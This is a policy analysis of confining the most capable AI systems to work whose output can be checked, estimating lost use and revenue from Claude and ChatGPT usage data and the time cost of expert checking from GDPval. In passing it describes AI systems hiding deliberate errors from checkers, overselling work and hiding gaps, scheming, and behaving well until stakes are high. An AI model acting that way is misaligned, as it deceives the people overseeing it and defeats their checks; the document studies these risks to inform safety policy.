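# Confining frontier AI to verifiable work: what it would cost and whether it could be enforced

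## What the restriction would forbid and how its cost is counted

A confinement rule would let people use the most capable AI systems only for work whose output someone can check, such as computer code that has to pass a set of tests or a mathematical proof that another program can verify line by line. It would forbid using them for advice on whether to sue, a plan to reorganise a company, or a forecast of how a rival government will respond to a threat, because nobody can tell easily and in time whether such output is good. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. It concerns the period when AI systems first become capable of serious harm and nobody yet knows how to make them trustworthy.

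In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky counted an earlier, related idea, "limited AI", among the main hopes for avoiding disaster. He meant systems such as those with short time horizons or those that only imitate what a particular person would write. A confinement rule instead limits how a system is used and leaves it as capable as its developer can make it.

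Verifiable work here means work that a program or a competent person can show to be right or wrong using far less time and money than it takes to produce. Work is hard to verify if its quality can be established only after a long delay, at great expense or through contested judgment. The two kinds differ in how much expert time, money and delay it takes to decide whether an output is good enough to rely on. This difference is a matter of degree, so any rule has to set a threshold.

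### Why checking would help

The argument for the rule starts with cases where a developer gives an AI system the opportunity to escape human control and relies on its motives to keep it from doing so. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the main difficulty is that nobody can test this reliance both safely and directly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* traces the same difficulty to the difference between situations that people can check and situations that they cannot. Where people cannot check, a system has to behave well for the right reasons, since nobody will catch it if it doesn't. A confinement rule would limit AI to work that people can check. For example, anyone can check a system's proposed prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together, so the system's motives hardly matter.

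A check protects only against what it covers, though. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a forum post with an early form of the rule, considers giving a powerful system only problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. In its example of what could go wrong, someone asks the system for a program that sorts a list and a proof that the sorting is correct. The system returns a program that sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war. The system can choose an answer for reasons of its own when many pass the check, but not when only one answer is right.

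One reply is to include the harm in what gets checked. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* (2024) sets out "guaranteed safe" AI, which needs a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world that the system acts on, and a verifier to connect the two. This works only to the extent that someone can describe the relevant world formally, which covers most of what matters for a sorting routine but almost nothing of what matters for a company merger.

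### Checking the output and checking the process

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes two ways people decide whether to trust a piece of work. They can examine the output, for example by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims. Or they can examine the process that produced it, by asking about the textbook's peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, often without anyone noticing.

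His example is a detective who examines a suspect's alibi, finds it detailed and consistent, and believes it. The alibi is persuasive partly because an ordinary suspect could not invent one so good, but a superintelligent suspect could. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch every innocent mistake and miss a bug that the programmer carefully hid.

The confinement rule is meant to provide safety through output checking alone. But professionals developed their everyday checks for work by human colleagues, whose honesty and typical errors they already know something about. Without that knowledge, a check that is now easy may take much more effort.

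Carlsmith also sorts research into three grades by how people judge the results. In the easiest, which he calls "number go up", a clear measurement either improves or doesn't, as with a model's error in predicting internet text. In the second, normal science, people judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These judgments are less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting them, and biologists and physicists have a good record of reaching agreement. The hardest grade is conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, in which people can only think and argue, with no answer to look up afterwards. The grade depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test.

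### Three versions of the rule

Under the strict version, a program does the checking. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A strict rule would require roughly the first four, since the last matters mainly for training.

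Under the moderate version, a competent person may do the checking, provided it takes little time and effort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The moderate rule would allow tasks like the photograph one and exclude those that are hard to supervise. Systematically flawed judgment feels like ordinary judgment to the person exercising it, so somebody would have to test the checkers, perhaps by planting subtle errors in their material, which Carlsmith suggests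 as an experiment for conceptual work.

The third version goes by domain. It closes whole fields, such as law or military planning, and leaves the rest open.

The table applies each version to one task from each of four fields.

| Field and task | Strict | Moderate | By domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: summarise a lease for the tenant's lawyer | Forbids; no program can judge whether the summary is fair | Allows; the lawyer compares it with the lease | Forbids if law is a closed field |
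| Management: draw up a staff rota within fixed limits on hours and leave | Allows | Allows | Forbids if management is a closed field |
| Strategy: advise a government whether a rival will back down | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if strategy is a closed field |
| Research: decide which line of work deserves next year's budget | Forbids | Forbids | Allows if research is an open field |

Tasks within the same field differ in how easily they can be checked. A lawyer can compare a summary with a lease in minutes, but even the verdict may not show whether a client should have settled a case. The rota passes every test, but *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document on company culture, whose value shows only later and indirectly, in profit. A government that wants to know how much fuel a convoy needs can check the arithmetic. In research, a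 proof qualifies under the strict rule, but Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks. A rule by domain would therefore ban some checkable tasks, such as the rota, along with the culture document, and allow some hard-to-check ones, such as the budget decision, along with the proof.

An outsider can at least understand it. The moderate version matches the danger more closely but leaves more room for argument and for relabelling, in which work judged by intuition is passed off as checked work. Even honest users will have trouble telling the two apart. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, in which an AI system attacks another to find its faults, looks clear-cut but involves many judgment calls about which behaviours to look for and how to present the results.

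The set of verifiable tasks can also change. Wei notes that advance preparation can make work checkable, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests does for a program that would be tedious to read. A developer willing to pay for the tests can therefore legitimately make a task verifiable. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (August 2026) suggests that whether a task looks unverifiable may depend as much on what current models are good at as on the task itself.

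### Four kinds of loss

Any safety measure has a safety tax, which is the money, speed or power a developer or state loses by adopting it. Under a confinement rule, different people lose different things, and adding these losses into one figure hides most of what matters.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models of its time. Under the restriction, it would lose sales for the forbidden uses and perhaps also some customers who wanted one system for everything.

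The restriction would make users less productive. The right measure of this loss is the difference between what the AI system would have contributed and what the next best option contributes, whether that is a weaker model, a human expert or nothing. The loss may be smaller than it looks. Wei argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. If so, the restriction would still allow the work that AI does best. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems oversold their work and hid its gaps, most of all where no program could easily check it. He was drawing mainly on his own use of two Anthropic models for unusually hard tasks at Redwood, an AI safety research group. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that these faults would shrink greatly within a year, but very likely that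 similar ones would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. One person's experience can't settle how much users would lose, but it does suggest that the forbidden work is worth less than it appears.

A state loses relative power if its officials and armed forces give up uses of AI that a rival keeps. How much it loses depends entirely on what the rival does.

Finally, the rule would slow AI research, including the safety research it is supposed to help. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, the work of making models more able. If they are right, the rule would slow alignment research more. A capabilities researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust it, but an alignment researcher cannot release a dangerous system to see what happens. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or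 weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher at the same institute wrote for colleagues, gives the example of a company, which can try to maximise its own value and learn from the result, whereas an end-to-end test of superintelligence could itself be catastrophic.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that much safety research is experimental and about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. If he is right, a moderate rule would leave most of it open to AI, and only the strict version would do great damage. But he grants that a safety case, the argument that a given system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual work, since someone has to combine the separate findings. Bowkis and colleagues add that this step can fail even when every finding is correct, because the findings share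 assumptions and therefore errors. Under the rule, people would have to combine the findings themselves.

### Bearing the loss alone or together

Each of these losses changes when others adopt the rule too, and they don't all change in the same direction.

If only one developer adopts the restriction, customers can get the withheld use from a rival, so the developer loses sales but its customers lose little. If every developer adopts it, users have no alternative and bear the full loss, while no company loses much ground to another. So the losses under a one-company rule, whether small for users or large for the company, are no evidence that an industry-wide rule would have similar effects. They may only show that customers can switch easily, in which case the one-company rule has also done little for safety.

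A rule shared by states could leave the balance of power among them roughly unchanged, although a government that expected to lead in AI would still give up that prospect. In research, restraint by one laboratory mostly changes which laboratory is ahead, while restraint by all of them slows the whole field, including any safety research the rule excludes.

The cost therefore depends heavily on how the rule is enforced. A single developer can impose it on its own products through terms of use and technical blocks, an industry can adopt it as a norm, with or without outside auditors, or governments can write it into an international agreement. A speaker in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one controlled by somebody else, who may be trying to convince you that all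 is well. A single developer mostly faces the first problem, while rivals and treaty partners face the second. All three routes are harder to enforce on open-weight models than on others, because their parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run them without the developer's rules.

### The argument that deference must come eventually

Greenblatt doubts that any such limit can last long, because refusing to defer to AI systems becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible as they improve (*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, February 2026). By deference he means that AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions, much of which nobody can check effectively. He expects systems at the level of top human experts to work perhaps more than thirty times faster than people. A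 project that reserved strategy for humans would then repeatedly have to wait for them, unlike rivals that deferred to AI. Deference could arrive task by task, and he thinks it will matter well before it is complete.

He says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time for safety work would be far better. He thinks other ways out, such as a pause of several decades, are possible but harder to achieve. If his forecast is right, a confinement rule would delay the original problem without solving it, because someone must still learn how to trust an AI system with work that people cannot check. A treaty would try to change the competitive conditions he assumes, so his argument applies most strongly to a developer acting alone.

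A rule that limits the use of AI but not its training would also allow capabilities to keep growing while the handover is put off. Greenblatt warns against this, and wants people to defer first to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming.

Carlsmith's plan suggests how developers could use the time. They would have AI systems work on safety experiments whose results people can evaluate, and use those results to get better at evaluating everything else. Karnofsky warned in 2022 that limited systems that can do safety research may also do huge amounts of research on making AI more capable. A confinement rule would not stop them, because so much of that research has measurable results.

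## How much AI use would be given up: the records of Claude use

What would be lost under a confinement rule depends first on how much of today's AI use it would stop. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic on what people use its Claude models for, gives a rough idea. Anthropic (2026) explains in the January edition that Claude itself sorts the anonymised transcripts by answering a fixed set of questions about each one, such as how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether the purpose was work, study or private life.

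In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic began labelling each conversation by the main thing it produced, using more than 30 types. Each conversation gets one label, so a session that yields a report and three emails counts once. The figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks that Claude does largely on its own. About 93 per cent of these conversations produced something. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. Grouped more broadly, conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance made up about a third, written deliverables another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. Anthropic lists no update to the index after 26 June 2026.

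### Sorting the outputs

None of these labels shows whether the output could be checked, so anyone estimating what the rule would stop must first judge whether each type is checkable.

Code and technical work (17 per cent) counts as verifiable, because a program can usually test it. Guidance (11 per cent) counts as hard to verify, because advice about a career or a family quarrel proves good or bad only much later, if ever. The other 72 per cent is mixed. A report may summarise figures the reader already has, or it may recommend a merger. Anyone can compare an explanation with a textbook, but the person who asked for it often doesn't know enough to spot an error. The mixed group also includes the 7 per cent of conversations that produced nothing.

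This sorting is crude, because some guidance is easy to check, such as how to descale a kettle, and some code is hard to check. Anthropic rates how much each type of output leaves to Claude's own judgment. Apps, websites and games rank near the top, while translations and calculations rank near the bottom. Many different apps would pass the same tests, so passing them gives less protection.

The strict version of the rule, under which a program does the checking, would stop all the mixed and hard-to-verify work. The low estimate of the loss assumes that all the verifiable work has adequate tests, and the high estimate assumes that only half does. The moderate version, under which a competent person may do the checking, would stop the hard-to-verify work and some of the mixed work. The low estimate assumes it would stop a quarter of the mixed work, and the high estimate assumes three quarters.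 These fractions are guesses, and for chat they affect the estimates more than anything Anthropic measured.

The same steps work for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, although the labels differ. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main activity. About 56 per cent were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents, and 17 per cent for operating software, such as deploying or configuring it. Both count as verifiable here, since a program can check, for example, whether a server is running. Planning or exploring accounted for 14 per cent and analysis or prose for 13 per cent, and both count as mixed.

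Other companies build Claude into their own products through its programming interface, or API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study that found software engineering accounted for nearly 50 per cent of the tool calls agents made through the public API. No other field had more than a few per cent. The estimate treats the software half as verifiable and the rest as mixed. This probably overstates the verifiable share of API use, because a tool call is a single action, such as running a command, and a coding agent may make dozens of them where an agent drafting a letter makes one.

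| Product | Verifiable | Mixed | Hard to verify | Lost under strict rule | Lost under moderate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and Cowork | 17% | 72% | 11% | 83–92% | 29–65% |
| API | 50% | 50% | – | 50–75% | 13–38% |
| Claude Code | 73% | 27% | – | 27–64% | 7–20% |

A rule that closes whole fields to AI is harder to place in the table, because the amount of use it stops depends on which fields it closes. Closing management alone would stop 4 per cent of Claude sessions. Computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30 per cent of sessions, so closing every other field would stop about 70 per cent.

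The strict rule's low estimate for Claude Code looks optimistic. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the transcript suggested that the user got what they wanted and contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching change saved to the project, or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that changed code, 34 per cent of those by people in software jobs met this standard. The other 66 per cent includes failures as well as successes that left no such evidence, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of coding is uncheckable. But most coding sessions now end without the evidence a strict rule would require, and users would have to spend time writing tests to supply it.

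People are also increasingly using coding tools for work other than coding. Between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent. An estimate based on all seven months therefore understates how much mixed work people were doing by April.

The labels are most reliable for the work that the rule would permit. Anthropic compared its model's labels for Claude Code sessions with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed, and more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. No similar record exists of whether advice was good.

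### Which models and whose users

A confinement rule applies only to the most capable systems, and most chat doesn't run on them. In the June data, Opus, which Anthropic described as its most capable line, handled 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations but 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions. If people use Opus for the same mix of work as the other models, a strict rule applied only to Opus would stop about 8 to 9 per cent of all chat and 15 to 34 per cent of all Claude Code sessions. Claude Code would then lose a larger share of its use than chat, the reverse of the ranking in the table.

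People probably choose Opus for their harder problems, so its mix of uses probably differs. Still, someone who wants a recipe or a polite email loses little by asking a weaker model. Personal use made up about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, and much of it consists of such requests. The heavy losses in the chat row would matter mainly if the rule covered every model a developer offers.

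OpenAI's ChatGPT has a different mix of users. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and other economists inside and outside OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts up to July 2025. About 4 per cent of the messages concerned computer programming, and more than 70 per cent were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent. By the method used for Claude, a strict rule would stop roughly 96 per cent or more of these messages.

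The moderate rule would rule out much less ChatGPT use than that figure implies, because in about two thirds of the writing requests users asked it to edit, translate or comment on text they had supplied, and they can compare the result with the original. The study is over a year old and leaves out OpenAI's API and business products, so it is weak evidence of where OpenAI now makes its money. But it suggests that a company with mostly consumer chat would give up more use under the same rule than one that mostly serves programmers. Developers who had to agree on a common rule would therefore start with different interests in how strict it should be.

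### From conversations to revenue

Investors often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. According to a Reuters columnist quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income.

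The chat row implies a loss of $39–43 billion a year under the strict rule and $14–31 billion under the moderate one only if every conversation earns the same amount. Conversations earn very different amounts, so these figures are nearly useless. In the June data, a work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text in which developers measure computing work) as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. The app conversation therefore used at least fifteen times as much computing as the explanation, and a customer who pays by usage is billed accordingly.

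Anthropic's accounts allow a better guess. The company published them in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese news article on the filing, reports that in the first half of the year about 80 per cent of revenue ($13.06 billion) came from customers who pay by usage and about 20 per cent ($3.22 billion) from subscriptions.

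Applied to the May run rate, that split gives about $37.6 billion from usage and $9.4 billion from subscriptions. If usage revenue fell by between the best Claude Code figure and the worst API figure, and subscription revenue fell by the chat figures, the moderate rule would cost $5 billion to $20 billion a year (roughly 11 to 43 per cent of revenue). The strict rule would cost $18 billion to $37 billion (roughly 38 to 78 per cent). Products match billing types only loosely, since many subscribers use Claude Code and many companies pay by usage for chat. Revenue has also grown since May. Sacra, a private research firm, reports $16.956 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year, which would raise all the dollar figures by almost half.

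The true loss of sales, both permitted and forbidden, could still fall outside these ranges. Spending by Anthropic's business users suggests a lower figure, because the heaviest spenders use Claude Code, the tool that a confinement rule would restrict least. Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). 华尔街见闻 reports that the top 5 per cent of those who do use it spend about 20 times as much, which would be up to $1,500 a month.

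A shortage of computing power also reduces the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. Anthropic would therefore lose almost the full price of each sale it gave up if it could not sell the freed computing power to someone else. But it says in the filing that demand exceeds the computing power it has, so if it stopped selling strategy advice, it could sell that capacity to programmers who are waiting for it.

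This works only while other customers are waiting for computing capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation, which would be one explanation for slower growth in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in contracts that Anthropic has signed for future computing capacity. The rule would hurt a developer with spare machines and fixed bills far more than one with customers waiting.

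The loss could exceed the ranges if customers leave. A bank whose lawyers and analysts lost access might prefer a single supplier and move its programmers too, and the developer would then lose sales that the rule allows. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. At the May run rate, losing an average customer among those five would cost about $2.4 billion a year, close to half of the moderate rule's low estimate. Moving is also fairly easy, since nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offer other developers' models.

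### Work that people do not yet give to AI

All these estimates are based on current use, which is probably a poor guide to how much people would eventually give up under the rule. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of what those people did with Claude. Managers were 23 per cent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 per cent of sessions.

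Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude mostly for things other than managing. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI lacks judgment and the ability to manage people. If they are right about today's models, a rule against AI management advice would give up little now but much more once the models improved, because the managers who would want the advice already use Claude.

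The gap may also partly reflect how Anthropic classifies sessions. It assigns them to occupations by task, so a manager who asks Claude to polish a memo announcing redundancies may count under writing, even though the memo is part of managing. That could account for some of the 4 per cent figure. The survey overrepresents frequent users and people who like answering surveys, and managers were 23 per cent of respondents, compared with 7 per cent of American workers. The comparison shows that counting sessions by task gives an incomplete picture of who depends on the product, but it can't show how large the future loss would be.

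Other evidence suggests that the work the rule would restrict is growing. Management, sales and law were the fastest-growing occupations outside software among Claude Code users. In the survey, close to six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it. Anthropic is planning for this growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* reports that the company values its opportunity in knowledge work at $40 trillion, the economic value that knowledge workers created worldwide in 2025. A company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to choose a large figure, but the figure still indicates that Anthropic would be reluctant to give up sales for knowledge work.

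There is a similar gap in science between what people use AI for and what they think matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes Anthropic's November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6 per cent of their time on it. The scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Judged by the usage records, a rule that allowed data analysis would seem to give up little AI use, even if it prevented AI from ever contributing much to the choice of what to study.

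Sales figures also leave out what developers do with their own models. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes use that extends well beyond code. As agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Under a moderate rule, a shortage of people to read this output could limit internal use before any outright ban did.

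## What it costs to check professional work: the GDPval experiment

Most chat in Anthropic's usage records falls into a mixed group, where the loss under a confinement rule depends on how much of the work a competent person could check cheaply. GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, provides a partial measurement of this. OpenAI paid experienced professionals to judge finished work from their own occupations and recorded how long they took.

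The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 American occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output and chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest.

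For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders who looked at the same work agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI built agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Both figures slightly overstate agreement, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. With that half credit, two graders who chose win, tie or loss at random, with equal chances, would score 56 per cent.

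GDPval also leaves out much of what makes professional work hard to check. It excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or conversation with other people, and graders rated 89 per cent of its tasks as well specified. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. GDPval takes that decision as given and tests the brief. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, so that it had to work out the context.

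### Scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6 per cent of the tasks. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a score of 70.9 per cent by December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, but does not say whether people or a model graded the work.

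OpenAI's later launch tables have no figure of this kind. *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead uses results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. *GPT-6 Astra* (September) has no GDPval result.

GDPval-AA rates models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three AI models has judged the work since June 2026, and human experts' work is rated at roughly 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866. If v2.1 still places experts' work at roughly 1,000, the AI judges would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to an expert's more than 99 times in 100.

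### When checking pays for itself

Suppose an expert needs H hours to do a task unaided and R hours to check an AI system's attempt, which is acceptable with probability w. If the attempt isn't acceptable, the expert does the task from scratch. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, the expected time with AI is R + (1 − w)H, so using AI saves time only if R is less than w × H. If H is seven hours and w is 0.476, checking must take less than about 3.3 hours.

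Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation with their own timings. A check took 109 minutes on average. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 per cent, slowed experts down. The small model o4-mini, at 29 per cent, roughly broke even, and GPT-5, at 39 per cent, made experts 1.12 times as fast. So in 2025 checking was already just quick enough for AI to save time.

The next table shows what happens as w rises, with H fixed at 7 hours and R at 1.8.

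| Share of attempts that are acceptable | Longest check worth making | Expected time with AI | Share of that time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | 3.3 hours | 5.5 hours | 33% |
| 70.9% | 5.0 hours | 3.8 hours | 47% |
| 84.9% | 5.9 hours | 2.9 hours | 63% |
| 100% | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 100% |

Even with a perfect model, an expert who checks all of its work is just under four times as fast as one working without it. OpenAI said models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but acknowledged that this left out human oversight, and the time spent checking accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

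All these figures count only a win or tie as acceptable, which is too strict for many users. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker than the human version. About 29 per cent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. If the sample is typical, fewer than one in five of all GPT-5's attempts were unusable. An employer who needed only adequate work could therefore have estimated w at above 80 per cent in 2025.

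The figure for R could be too high, because the graders had to read at least two pieces of work and a user would have only one. It could also be too low, because the graders had an expert's version to compare against, which makes omissions much easier to spot, while a lawyer checking an AI draft has nothing to compare it with.

For a confinement rule, the ratio of R to H matters more than the time saved. Checking took about a quarter as long as doing the work, whereas multiplying two prime factors takes a negligible fraction of the time needed to find them. The rule's threshold would therefore determine whether it allowed a great deal of professional work. A moderate rule that allowed any check taking up to half as long as the original work would admit the average GDPval task, but a limit of a tenth would exclude it.

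### The pay of lawyers and managers

According to the wage figures that Patwardhan and colleagues used to choose their occupations, American lawyers earn about $137 billion a year in total. The seven occupations with "manager" in their titles earn about $978 billion, a third of the pay of all 44 occupations, although management tasks make up only 4 per cent of Claude sessions. General and operations managers earn nearly half of that $978 billion. That total excludes first-line supervisors, who earn another $255 billion. Software developers, whose work is the easiest to test, earn $239 billion.

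A rule by domain that closed law and management would therefore keep the most capable AI systems out of occupations whose workers earn about $1.1 trillion. The loss would be far smaller, because people would go on doing the work. At the April 2026 success rate, AI saves about 59 per cent of the time on a seven-hour task, even with every output checked. If these workers spent a tenth of their time on tasks like GDPval's, the saving would be worth about $66 billion a year in wages. Nobody has measured the actual share, which might be much higher for a lawyer who drafts contracts than for a manager who spends the day in meetings. A moderate rule with a generous threshold would keep most of this saving, since an expert checks the output.

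### When the checker is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the expert always judges correctly, but GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. If all graders are equally likely to reach the right verdict and their errors are independent, that rate of agreement means each is right about 82 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because some disagreements were about style, where there may be no right verdict.

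Suppose the expert checking the work accepts 18 per cent of bad work and rejects 18 per cent of good work. At the 2025 success rate of 47.6 per cent, the expected time barely changes, from 5.5 hours to 5.4, but about a fifth of the accepted work is bad. Accepting a bad piece of work saves the expert the seven hours needed to redo it, so a firm that tracked only time would not notice the errors. At a success rate of 84.9 per cent, only about 4 per cent of the accepted work is bad, but the expected time rises from 2.9 to 3.7 hours because the expert rejects and redoes more good work.

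Whether AI is still worth using then depends on how much damage a missed failure does. A wrong figure in a slide deck may take minutes to fix, but a client can lose a whole claim if their lawyer misses the deadline for filing a lawsuit. On these assumptions, the 2025 model stops being worthwhile once the damage from a missed failure exceeds the value of about 17 hours of expert time, and the 2026 model once it exceeds about 120 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

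These error rates also cover only ordinary mistakes. GDPval contains no deliberately hidden errors like the bug in Carlsmith's example, so a checker who does well on it could do much worse against a system that hides its errors on purpose.

### Why firms would skip the check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets exponentially cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verification gets cheaper much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. As this gap widens, AI systems can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu divide work into four zones.

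| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A confinement rule would in effect bar AI from the Runaway Risk Zone. Little would be lost in the Pure Tacit Zone today, because AI can't do that work cheaply anyway. But as automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the Pure Tacit Zone into the Runaway Risk Zone, and the rule forbids more and more work that people would want AI to do.

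In this theory, a firm may profit from using unchecked AI even when the economy as a whole loses, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the damage falls on other people, often later. Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output satisfies whatever the firm measures but fails to do what people wanted.

GDPval's figures show that as models improve, a firm has reason to leave more serious work unchecked, even if it bears all the damage from its own mistakes. If an expert's check catches every failure, checking the output and redoing the failures takes an average of R + (1 − w)H hours per task. If the firm skips the check, each bad output does damage worth D hours, an average loss of (1 − w)D per task. Skipping is therefore the better choice whenever D is less than H + R/(1 − w). That limit is about 10 hours at the 2025 success rate, 19 hours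 at the April 2026 rate, and 187 hours for a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

A firm that bears only part of the damage from a failure will skip checks that are worth making. Suppose a failure does 100 hours' worth of damage, of which the firm suffers 15. At the April 2026 success rate, checking takes 2.9 hours per task and prevents an expected 15 hours of damage. The firm skips the check because its own share of that damage is only about 2.3 hours, less than the time the check takes.

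Liability law would not fix a further problem. A firm estimates w from past work, so a system that behaved well until the stakes were high would have an excellent record, which would strengthen the case for not checking its work.

### Whether human checking stays scarce

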